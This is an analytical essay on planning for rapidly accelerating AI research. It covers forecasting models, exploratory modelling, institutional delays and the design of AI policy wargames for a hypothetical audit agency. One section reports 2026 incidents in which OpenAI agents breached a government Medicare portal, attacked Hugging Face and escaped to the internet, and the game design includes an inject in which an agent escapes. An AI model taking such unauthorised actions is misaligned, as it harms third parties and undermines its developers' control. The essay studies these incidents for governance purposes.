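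Sceptics had a better case before November. In late September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the evidence did not show one, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagrees with the sceptics but concedes that the public models alone allow such a reading, with one jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes visible when three unreleased models are included. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone outside a developer, as the agency's auditors would be, can measure the loop from released products.

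Even if METR is right about the speed, the loop may not sustain itself. A twofold speed-up could be a single step to a constant higher pace, or the start of a pace that keeps rising. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The threshold from Cunningham and colleagues is one way to test which is happening. Anthropic's staff told METR they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These reports put the loop above the threshold if the two models are less than about 4.5 points apart on the index, and below it if they are further apart.

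Self-reports may be a poor guide, though. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI speeds up only the research, not the supply of chips or data, so doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling the research work. Anthropic's figures fit this. If a 12-fold gain in productivity makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by just 16 per cent. Either the staff overestimate their gains or something else already holds progress back. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but a bottleneck can cancel out most of a productivity gain without stopping acceleration entirely.

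Within a week of METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Of the model runs that matched the speed-up, half reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

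Nearly all the runs conflicted with the new evidence. Discarding such runs is sensible, but when only the extreme tail of a model survives, the model's structure may be wrong, and the surviving runs share that structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. They also published in a hurry and warned of possible mistakes. Their new dates give the agency good reason to start automated research in *Sprint* in 2027, but not to drop *Common standard*.

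### Running many futures to find where a plan fails

When figures are this uncertain, analysts can use exploratory modelling, in which they run the calculation with many combinations of values and look for the conditions in which a plan fails. Robust decision making is a well-known form of this. The agency gains little from calculating a single future from the best estimate of each figure.

The agency's plan is to audit each model in three months. The team counts it as a failure if developers are replacing models faster than that at the end of 2030. Assuming again that every doubling of research produces one new model, the team varies four things:

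- *r* is 0.8, 1 or 1.2.
- A shortage of chips for experiments either halves the *r* in the formula or has no effect.
- The first doubling of research takes 2, 4 or 8 months.
- AI systems take over the research at the start of 2027, 2028 or 2029.

This makes 54 combinations, few enough for a spreadsheet. The plan fails in ten. In all ten, there is no shortage of chips for experiments and *r* is at least 1. In nine of them, the first doubling takes 4 months or less. The date on which AI takes over the research, which forecasters argue about most, changes the result only when *r* is 1.2, chips are plentiful and the first doubling takes 8 months. In that case, the plan fails if AI takes over the research in 2027 but not if it does so later.

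Next, the team repeats the runs with faster audits that take six weeks each, and the failures fall from ten to six. In the remaining six, *r* is 1.2, nothing holds back experiments, and the first doubling takes 4 months or less. Five of them reach infinity before the end of 2030. The team still counts these as failures, but they mainly show that the formula has broken down.

A real study might have a dozen uncertainties and thousands of runs, with values drawn at random from the ranges. Free software such as the EMA Workbench can do the runs. There are too many results to spot a pattern by eye, so analysts use a search procedure that trims the ranges a little at a time until most of the remaining runs are failures. They might find, for example, that the plan usually fails when *r* is above 1.05 and the first doubling takes less than five months. The director can discuss that finding without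 seeing any of the runs.

Ten failures in 54 do not mean a 19 per cent chance of failure, because nobody claims that the values are equally likely.

### Whether a handful of scenarios is enough

Advocates of exploratory modelling argue that AI governance is too complex for traditional scenario planning. Even CFG's nine yes-or-no questions had 512 possible sets of answers. After a blockade of Taiwan, for instance, a planner would have to ask what happens to the chip factories, how many chips each government has in stock, and whether a new administration will keep its predecessor's promises. If a team has prepared for only the four or five most likely futures, one unlikely event may make its plan useless.

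This is a strong argument against picking a few scenarios because they seem likely, but a weaker one against picking a few that call for different decisions, because many futures call for the same decision. Across the agency's 54 combinations, the decision depends on whether developers replace their models before an audit can finish. Two scenarios could cover that, provided the team had first worked out that this was the question to ask.

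Thousands of runs can also give false confidence, because they vary only what the modellers included. The AI Futures Project explored wide ranges of values, but METR's findings still surprised the project's staff. Written scenarios have blind spots too, but readers can object to a story more easily than to an equation. If several organisations adapt the same base model, they may all miss the same danger, whereas separate teams writing their own scenarios would probably make different mistakes.

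The agency can calculate how often models appear at a given *r*, but some of what it needs to know, such as whether a foreign developer would let its auditors in, has no credible equation. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes policies meant to work across a range of possible paths. It says it is unclear how much AI is accelerating its own development, since the leading developers do not report systematically on how much of the work they have automated.

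The complexity argument therefore justifies doing the runs before settling on the scenarios, but not handing the director 54 futures, let alone thousands. The agency's team rewrites *Sprint* so that AI takes over the research early in 2027 and experiments do not hold it back. In *Common standard*, a shortage of chips for experiments now keeps progress slow. The team also adds six-week audits to the options. In all 54 runs, however, the developers and governments behave the same way whatever happens. No government stops a training run after an accident, and no developer slows down when its rivals agree to do the same.

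## Adding people and institutions that learn and respond

The agency's team gives each developer and government in *Sprint* and *Common standard* a response rule so that they react to events. The rule sets out what the actor observes, how late the information arrives, how the actor updates its beliefs, what it can do, and how long acting takes.

### A response rule for each actor

The team starts with the agency itself, a leading developer and the developer's home government. The entries are invented first guesses.

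| | The agency | A leading developer | Its home government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes | Released models, incident notices | Its own tests, rivals' releases | Public incidents, the rival state's progress |
| How late | Three months or more | Days | Weeks |
| Updates | Closes half the gap every half-year | Quickly on rivals, slowly on risks | Little until an incident, then a lot |
| Can do | Hire, change methods, ask for access | Pause training, restrict or open access | Seek promises, pass laws, block a release |
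| Acting takes | Two years to recruit | Days | A month for promises, a year for a law |

The delay in getting information and the delay in acting on it have separate entries because they have different remedies. Better monitoring shortens the first, while spare staff and plans prepared in advance shorten the second.

The writers then turn the entries into rules that events could contradict, such as "After a serious incident becomes public, the developer stops its largest training run for two weeks, unless a rival is less than three months behind." Each rule should include when the response ends as well as what triggers it, because a two-week pause and a two-year pause lead to very different scenarios.

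### Changing an action or changing the thinking behind it

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold. The people in the room can also ask whether they chose the right temperature, or notice an open window. The organisation theorist Chris Argyris used the term single-loop learning for corrections like the thermostat's, and double-loop learning for questioning the goals and assumptions behind them.

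In *Sprint*, the agency can respond to a growing backlog by hiring more auditors, which changes only its actions. If it concludes that developers will always replace a model before the audit ends, and starts auditing how they test their models instead, it has changed its model of the world. It changes its goal if the director decides that the unit should detect incidents early rather than approve models.

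Institutions find it hard to change course, because somebody has to admit that an approved plan was based on a mistake, and a new goal may need a minister's consent. The team therefore writes down how much evidence an institution would need before it rethinks its approach, so that it doesn't do so just because the plot needs it. In *Sprint*, the agency changes its method only after developers have replaced four models in a row before the auditors could report on them.

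### How far belief falls behind

Suppose AI capability starts at 1 on some index and doubles every half-year. The agency also starts with a belief of 1, and every half-year it moves its belief halfway to the latest measurement.

| Half-years | Capability | Belief | Belief ÷ capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.75 | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 5.4 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
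| 4 | 16 | 10.7 | 0.67 | 5.3 |

The ratio settles near two thirds, while the gap roughly doubles each time. In general, if the agency closes a share *a* of the gap in each period,

new belief = old belief + *a* × (capability − old belief).

Once the ratio has settled, belief grows by the same factor *g* as capability, so the old belief equals the new one divided by *g*. Substituting this gives

belief ÷ capability = *ag* ÷ (*g* − 1 + *a*).

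With *a* = 0.5 and *g* = 2, the ratio is about 0.67. If capability grew fourfold every half-year, the ratio would be 0.57. If capability still doubled but the agency closed only a quarter of the gap, the ratio would be 0.4.

When the agency believes capability is two thirds of its actual level, its belief is only about three and a half months out of date. If measurements also arrive half a year late, the believed level falls to one third of the actual one. The time needed to act does far more damage. Suppose that after two years the agency designs its unit for the capability level it believes is current, 10.7, and then takes two more years to recruit. By the time the unit starts work, capability has reached 256, so the auditors are prepared for about 4 per cent of that level. Perfect information on the day of the decision would raise this to only 6 per cent, but recruiting in one year instead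 of two would raise it to 17 per cent.

The agency could also learn the trend and raise its estimate in advance. Its estimate is then exactly right as long as capability keeps doubling. If progress stops at 16 but the agency keeps expecting a doubling and corrects half of its error each time, its next three estimates are 24, 32 and 40. An agency that only followed the latest measurements would estimate 13.3, 14.7 and 15.3. In a scenario where progress might slow, the agency therefore needs a rule for revising its growth assumption as well as its estimate.

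### Sterman's experiments on delays

John Sterman, whose advice on loop diagrams the agency's team followed earlier, used a similar updating formula to describe how people forecast their customers' orders. In his experiment, reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), most players' orders varied too little to show whether they updated their forecasts this way. The results on how people handle delays are much clearer.

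The experiment used the Beer Distribution Game, in which four people run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week each player fills incoming orders and orders more beer from the next stage up, but orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Storing a case costs $0.50 a week and failing to deliver one costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

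Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players and discarded those with serious record-keeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, including students and executives. Games with high costs were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the remaining sample probably overstates how well people played.

Even so, teams' costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. Sterman estimates that players took account of only 34 per cent of the beer they had ordered but not yet received, and that only five of the 44 took account of more than two thirds. He compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived.

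Afterwards, most players thought that customer demand had surged and then collapsed, and few blamed their own orders. Sterman concluded that people may learn little from experience if they blame the swings on outside events, because they then try to improve their forecasts instead of their ordering.

Hidden information and time pressure do not fully explain the result. In an earlier experiment by Sterman, players working alone made investment decisions for a simulated economy, with full information and no time limit, and they also produced large cycles. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player in a similar supply chain how likely each level of customer demand was, and orders still swung more at each stage further from the customer.

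The agency could make the same mistake with recruits. Suppose it has 60 vacancies, hires enough people each quarter to fill half the remaining shortfall, and waits a year for each recruit to start. If it doesn't count the people it has already hired, it will hire 30 people a quarter, or 120 before the first of them arrives. Sterman doubts that a real manager would forget outstanding orders. He thinks the problem in actual markets is that competitors can't see one another's orders. Regulators in several countries could have the same problem if each started a new audit office after the same incident, without knowing how many auditors the others were about to hire.

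Whether training helps depends on what people practise. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, found in two experiments that players of the beer game improved significantly with repetition. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman tested graduate students before and after an introductory course in system dynamics. Their understanding of how stocks build up improved, though a minority still assumed that a stock must rise and fall with its inflow. Phuah (2010) found that a new way of teaching the same idea produced no significant gain, while conventional teaching did.

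These results justify letting an institution in a scenario get better at tasks it does often and can check quickly, such as handling routine incident reports. A government facing its first large AI emergency has not had that practice, so the team should not assume that it will handle the delays well. The 34 per cent figure comes from a game about beer and does not show how governments behave. The writers can test whether the decision changes by trying actors who ignore responses already under way and actors who take full account of them.

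### Learning by doing

Practice can also make work cheaper. In many industries, unit cost has fallen by a roughly fixed share each time cumulative output doubled, a pattern the engineer T. P. Wright reported for aircraft in 1936. If the share is *s*, the cost after *n* doublings is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup> times the initial cost. At 20 per cent per doubling, the eighth unit costs about half as much as the first.

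This suggests one way for the agency to cut its audits from three months to six weeks. Suppose its 120 auditors work in 12 teams of ten, and the time per audit falls by 20 per cent each time the number of completed audits doubles. If the teams share what they learn, they finish 12 audits in the first three months, and the next batch takes less than six weeks. If each team learns only from its own work, reaching roughly the same speed takes about 16 months. Both figures assume that the audits are alike. If a new kind of model makes the old methods useless, the teams have to start learning again.

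For AI, the assumption is reasonable where people repeat similar work, such as building data centres or running established tests. It is much weaker for the newest models, because developers build few of them and each is different. The research loop in the previous section is similar, except that costs fall with cumulative research effort rather than with output. Data on costs and output can also mislead. Lower prices increase sales, so costs can fall as output rises even if nobody has learned from practice.

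Safety does not necessarily improve as developers run more AI agents. A developer can learn from an agent's misbehaviour only if somebody notices it, and in one case in 2026 noticing took nearly two months.

### The incidents of June to October 2026

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

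From 11 to 13 July, many OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

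In September another research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, which implies that the pause began on 20 September. The Associated Press had reported the pause by 25 September in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

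| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | 11–13 July | 20 September |
| Detection by OpenAI | By 12 August | 20 July | 20 September |
| Disclosure | To Services Australia, 10 September | By Hugging Face, 16 July | By 25 September |
| Company response | New measures, described to an inquiry on 6 October | Pause announced 18 August; largest run on hold until 28 August | Pause from 20 September to 1 October |
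| Government response | Review under way by 24 September; recommendations accepted 10 November | White House accord, 29 September | The same accord |

Counted in days from the start of each event, the delays are as follows.

| Days until | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection by OpenAI | Up to 54 | 9 | 0 |
| Disclosure | 83 | 5 | Up to 5 |
| Pause in training | – | 38 | 0 |
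| Government response | Up to 97 for the review, 144 for acceptance | 80 | 9 |

In the Medicare case, most of the delay came before the government knew anything. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email reporting it, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A legal duty to report at once would have removed most of the 29 days, but OpenAI would still have taken as long to find the breach.

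The incidents also came to light out of order. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the July attack, and by 12 August it had recorded the June breach. A developer that starts looking harder will report more incidents even if its agents behave no worse than before, and scenario writers should allow for this.

### How far the responses went

Australia acted quickly once it knew about the hack. Two weeks after OpenAI's email, The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported the review. On 29 September, CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that departments had to check the security of outdated systems. A week later, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's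 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Reports differ on what the Australian government decided on 10 November. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says that Australia will make AI companies report behaviour like this breach immediately. But the 18 recommendations the government accepted only ask officials to consider a reporting duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no rule or start date. This difference matters more for a scenario than the announcement does, because developers can choose not to report until the duty exists. The government may introduce a law on AI safety in 2027.

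In the American accord, six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February.

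The accord gives the government no power to block a release, so American rules still count as light in the team's scenarios. An incident can therefore produce a visible response without moving the world out of *Sprint*. Six companies looking for outside auditors at the same time could also make it harder for the agency to recruit.

OpenAI's responses became faster, from a pause announced 38 days after the July attack began to one on the day of the September escape. OpenAI may not have learned as much as this suggests, because it found the three incidents in different ways, and the September escape came only 23 days after it had restarted its largest run. It did more than pause in September, though. It had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access when training resumed. However, METR and Redwood Research, another AI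 safety organisation, had themselves found weaknesses in an earlier review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

These events are good evidence against scenarios in which nobody reacts, but they cannot show how strongly developers and governments will usually react, because all three incidents involved one company within a few months. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and most of those cases are missing from the tables. Undetected incidents have no detection date, so an average of known cases will probably make detection look faster than it is.

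Responses are also hard to match to their causes. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies as part of growing pressure after the summer's breaches. But Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The White House accord followed several incidents and weeks of public argument, so the nine days between the September escape and the signing are a poor measure of how fast the American government reacts.

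The team corrects two of its guesses. The developer may now take up to two months to notice an incident, and its home government may take three months to obtain voluntary promises. The team then writes two versions of the rule for what the government does next. In one, the promises calm the public, pressure for a law fades, and developers stop admitting foreign auditors within six months. In the other, a second serious incident within a year leads the government to make the promises binding, and auditors keep their access. The unit is worth far more to the agency under the second version, but the team has no evidence to show which one a government in a race would follow.

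## Designing and running the game

The agency's team still has three questions for the players: whether fast progress leads to a race or an agreement, whether a racing government would accept strict rules after an incident, and whether developers would keep admitting foreign auditors once promises had calmed the public. Players can explore these questions by taking on roles and making the choices themselves, as long as the designers haven't built the answers into the rules.

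### What the game is for

Elizabeth Bartels, who has studied policy games at RAND, points out that designers build research games to produce specific types of information, so no single design suits every purpose. She distinguishes games for exploring a system, comparing conditions, inventing options and evaluating actions. The purpose determines whom to invite, how long to play and what to write down.

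| Purpose | A question for the agency | Players | Length and number of games | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a system | How do developers and governments respond to one another after an incident? | People who know different actors well | One or two long games, so that responses can build up | Who reacted to what, and why |
| Compare conditions | Does a second incident lead to stricter rules? | Similar groups in every game | Many short games that differ in one condition | The same few decisions, in the same form each time |
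| Invent options | How could auditors check a model they are not allowed to see? | People with different backgrounds | Short, with time to rework ideas | Every proposal, including the rejected ones |
| Evaluate actions | Can a 200-person unit keep up with new models? | Opponents who want the plan to fail | Long enough for the plan to start working | Results against a standard set beforehand |

Comparing conditions takes the most games, since two groups may decide differently just because their members differ. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND ran about a cyberattack by AI agents. One group consisted of 11 current or former government officials, while another had one official and 11 analysts. The researchers also changed the scenario slightly between games. These differences suited their purpose of collecting ideas from many kinds of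 people, but they mean the four games cannot show which facts would change a government's decision.

A game that evaluates a plan is easy to rig, even by accident. *Wargaming for Security Analysis* lists among common pitfalls building a game to prove that a preferred plan works. It advises designers to start with a question and have a reviewer attack the design. Lawfare treats teaching as a separate use from exploration and analysis, and a teaching game can be simplified more. A teacher can arrange the rules so that every race ends badly, but the agency would learn nothing from such a game.

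The director also has to decide how broad the question should be. Broad questions tend to produce topics for further analysis, and focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses, according to War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*. The agency chooses to explore a system, but with a focused question: how would the leading developer and its home government respond to a serious incident, and would the agency keep its access to the developer's models?

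The causal loop diagram helps the team decide what to put in the game. *Systems Thinking and Wargaming* (2019) recommends using systems thinking to find the processes a game must represent. The agency's game needs the loops for rivalry and regulation, but it can leave investment in the background because none of the agency's three questions is about money.

### Three games about AI

In Intelligence Rising, the game that Avin and colleagues developed, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Its player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, describe four to six turns of about half an hour each. In each turn, a team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, using its military, soft or cyber power or its budget. It also assigns its researchers to basic technologies or to products. For example,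 a general language model attracts more researchers, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. Once all the teams have chosen, the facilitator uses dice to resolve their actions together and describes how the world has changed.

A team wins if it safely develops transformative AI, or if it leads in one kind of power by three points for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

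These rules were added later. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge research centre where the game began, explains that players could originally do anything they liked, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. Fixed roles, resources and dice made the games more consistent, opened them to a wider range of people and required less expertise from the facilitator. However, they also mostly limit players to actions the designers have thought of.

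The AI Futures Project's exercise keeps more of the original freedom. Each player has their own role, such as a company's safety team or the Chinese government, and somebody plays the AI systems. Players try to do what their actor would realistically do. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives April 2027 as the start of the game. By then, in the scenario, an American company has built an AI that is superhuman at coding, and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this date because they thought it was the last point in *AI 2027* that was close to a robust prediction. They expected governments to consider extreme moves after that point. A more recent event listing, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a game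 that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

RAND's "Day After" games take two hours and need no preparation from the players. In the version Smith and colleagues describe, the players act as members of the Principals Committee, a group of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the group on a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players discuss who did it and what the president should do. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents nobody controls. They advise the president again, then look back at their first advice.

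The organisers write the second turn in advance, so the players' advice has little effect on the crisis. This makes the game easy to repeat but less useful for studying how several actors respond to one another. Girven, also at RAND, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios within a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now reports hundreds of simulations. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a different game about how human-level AI would affect relations between states and their leaders' decisions.

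| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | "Day After" games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 4–12, in four teams | 8–14, in individual roles | 10–16, in one team |
| Length | About 4 hours | 3–4 hours | 2 hours |
| Time covered by a turn | 2 years | 1–3 months | Set by the scenario |
| Choices | Two actions and a research allocation | Anything realistic for the role | Advice on a crisis |
| What decides the results | Facilitator and dice | Facilitator, with dice if uncertain | Mostly the prepared scenario |
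| Best suited to | Rivalry over many years | A rapid chain of reactions | Finding gaps in preparation |

The agency borrows opposing teams from Intelligence Rising, the AI player from the AI Futures exercise and standardised notes from RAND, but it can't use any of the three unchanged. Two-year turns, for instance, would put an incident, the promises that follow it and a new law in the same turn.

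### Roles, goals and the starting point

The agency invites ten players and gives each team a goal that the others do not see.

| Team | Players | Private goal |
|---|---|---|
| Home government of the leading developer | Head of government, leader of the legislature | Stay ahead of the rival state without losing the next election |
| Rival state | Head of government, head of its main developer | Close the gap, or make the other side slow down |
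| Leading developer | Chief executive, head of safety | Release first, and avoid a disaster that would shut the company |
| The agency | Head of the audit unit, chief negotiator | Examine the strongest models while they are still in use |
| Press and public | One player | Find out what the others are hiding |
| AI systems | One player | On a sealed card |

Before the game, the facilitator tosses a coin to decide whether the AI systems share their developers' aims, and writes the result on the sealed card. Only the facilitator and the AI player know it until the debrief, the discussion after play. The AI in the AI Futures exercise also follows human intentions in some games and not in others.

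Goals give players something to argue about, but a way to win can distort their choices. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a blog post about a game for dozens of people, points out that private victory conditions would tempt players to sabotage one another when they were supposed to be containing an AI. The designer kept some form of victory anyway because he thought a game without one would be unsatisfying. That is a fair choice when players need a reason to stay engaged. The agency sets goals but keeps no score because it wants to learn what governments would do.

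Players also need to understand their roles. Avin and colleagues found that many had some idea what an American president cares about but not what the head of an AI laboratory does. The agency therefore looks for a former legislator, a diplomat who knows the rival state and someone who has worked for a developer. Its own director plays the leading developer's chief executive and must decide whether to let foreign auditors in. An outsider plays the head of the audit unit.

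The game starts in January 2028, a year after AI systems in *Sprint* begin doing most AI research. The designers remove the military protection of developers and the auditors' loss of access from the story because they want the players to make these decisions. They add the audit unit and assume the director approved it in early 2027. Its auditors start full work in early 2029, so players can react to the unit before and after it opens.

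### Turns, secrets and injects

The team uses the response rules to choose how much time each turn covers. A law takes a year to pass, so a game of four one-month turns would end before any law could pass. The agency settles on four six-month turns, so that a law takes two turns and a short pause in training fits within one.

Intelligence Rising gives each team two actions a turn. With six teams, a facilitator would have to resolve 12 actions in eight minutes, or 40 seconds for each. The agency allows one action per team, which doubles the time for each. Players can still talk, threaten and make deals as much as they like.

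A team may keep its action secret by writing it on a card for the facilitator. Secrecy matters here because the agency wants to know what developers would hide from auditors. It also means the facilitator has to remember who knows what, so one assistant keeps a list of the secrets and which teams have discovered each one.

Players need something scarce to compete for, but one resource is enough. In the agency's game, it is one developer's lead over its rival, which starts at four months. A two-month pause shortens the lead by two months, so the team can test its guess that a developer will not pause if its rival is less than three months behind.

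The main inject is a serious incident in the second turn. The facilitator privately tells the leading developer that one of its agents has escaped and shut down payment systems in two countries. Everyone else learns only that the systems are down. The developer can report its role, investigate quietly or blame somebody else. The inject doesn't mention public anger or demands for strict rules, because an inject should describe an event and let the players decide how to react.

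A second attack follows at the start of the fourth turn, about a year after the first. The third turn shows whether the government's interest fades when nothing else goes wrong, and the fourth shows whether another incident revives it. If the leading developer has stopped all its agents by then, the facilitator moves the attack to its rival.

### Deciding what happens

The quickest way to adjudicate is for the facilitator to judge the result and announce it. In the free-form version of Intelligence Rising, results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", an understanding of how AI and politics work. An expert can adjudicate almost any action this way, but how well depends on the time available. One player of the AI Futures exercise, commenting on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, wanted accurate responses to creative strategies and felt limited by the facilitator's quick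 decisions.

Adjudication by argument is slower but shows people's reasons. *Wargaming for Security Analysis* recommends a form in which a player states an action and explains why it should work, someone else explains why it might fail, and the facilitator then decides and updates the story. This works well for politics, although a persuasive player may succeed where the real actor would not.

Dice allow unlikely events to happen, and players are less likely to blame the facilitator for a bad roll than for a bad decision. A model, which can be as simple as a printed table, treats the same action the same way every time. It suits quantities such as money or computing power but cannot handle an action its builders left out.

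The agency models the pace of AI with the formula for *Sprint*, with *r* at 1.2 and a first doubling of research that takes four months from January 2027. To keep the formula from reaching infinity during the game, the team sets aside one month of every doubling for training runs. If each doubling produces one new model, a developer releases two models in the first turn, three in each of the next two and four in the fourth. By the last turn, new models appear every six to seven weeks, so a six-week audit finishes just before the next release if the developer grants access on the first day.

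Each player decides whatever their role controls. The facilitator settles everything else by argument, and rolls dice only when the argument leaves more than one outcome open.

### One roll of the dice

Before the real game, the agency's staff hold a trial run without the leader of the legislature. After the first incident, the head of government asks the legislature for the power to block any model that fails a safety test. Nobody plays the legislature, so the facilitator has to roll dice to decide its response.

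Under the rule in Intelligence Rising, a 5 or a 6 is a success. A single die therefore fails two times in three. Suppose one success is enough, however many dice the facilitator rolls. All *n* dice fail with probability (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of getting the new power is

1 − (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Dice | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if two successes are needed |
|---|---|---|
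| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |

A facilitator who believes that a government in a race will not hold back its own developers rolls one die. Another, who expects public anger to win, rolls three. If the dice come up 3, 2 and 6, the first facilitator sees only the 3, and the rules for developers stay light. The second also sees the 6, and the rules become strict. Both followed the rules of the game and could attribute the result to the dice, even though their own expectations determined how many they rolled.

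The agency wants to learn from the players whether a government in a race would accept strict rules, but the facilitator largely decides the answer by choosing the number of dice. After the trial, the team therefore adds a player to lead the legislature and uses dice only for matters the game isn't meant to investigate, such as whether journalists discover a secret.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the head of government may try again every turn, at least one of four attempts will succeed in 80 per cent of games with one die and 99 per cent with three. A stubborn player will therefore usually get strict rules adopted, even if the facilitator thinks they are unlikely. The team's remedy is to refuse a second attempt unless something relevant has changed.

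Dice rules for research also contain assumptions. Avin and colleagues gave each project one die per unit of research talent. If a 5 or 6 counts as a success and a project needs only one, a second unit of talent raises the chance of success by 22 percentage points, while a sixth raises it by only 4. The rule therefore builds in diminishing returns to research talent, whether or not the designers intended this.

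Before a roll, the facilitator and an assistant each write down the event's chance as a percentage, without seeing the other's estimate. If the two differ by more than 20 points, they ask the players for more arguments. Otherwise they pick the closest row of the table. A roll that needs only one success always has at least a one-in-three chance, so a rare event needs two successes. A note-taker records both percentages and the roll so that the team can later ask how the story would have gone with different odds.

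### A four-hour run sheet

The players receive a two-page briefing and their role sheets a week ahead. On the day, the facilitator works from this schedule.

| Clock | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:25 | Briefing | The facilitator explains the purpose, the rules and the world of January 2028. Players write down what they expect to happen. |
| 0:25–0:40 | Planning | Teams meet in private and agree on a first action. |
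| 0:40–1:15 | Turn 1, January–June 2028 | Developers release two models each, and the agency negotiates for access. |
| 1:15–1:50 | Turn 2, July–December 2028 | The leading developer receives the private note about its escaped agent. |
| 1:50–2:00 | Break | The facilitator and assistants check the list of secrets. |
| 2:00–2:35 | Turn 3, January–June 2029 | The audit unit starts full work, and no new incident occurs. |
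| 2:35–3:10 | Turn 4, July–December 2029 | A second attack occurs. |
| 3:10–3:20 | Silent writing | Players write alone what would happen next and what surprised them. |
| 3:20–4:00 | Debrief | The facilitator reveals the secrets, and players dispute the results. |

Each turn begins with five minutes of news from the facilitator. The teams then have 12 minutes to negotiate and five to write their actions. The facilitator takes eight minutes to resolve the actions and five to tell everyone what they would know.

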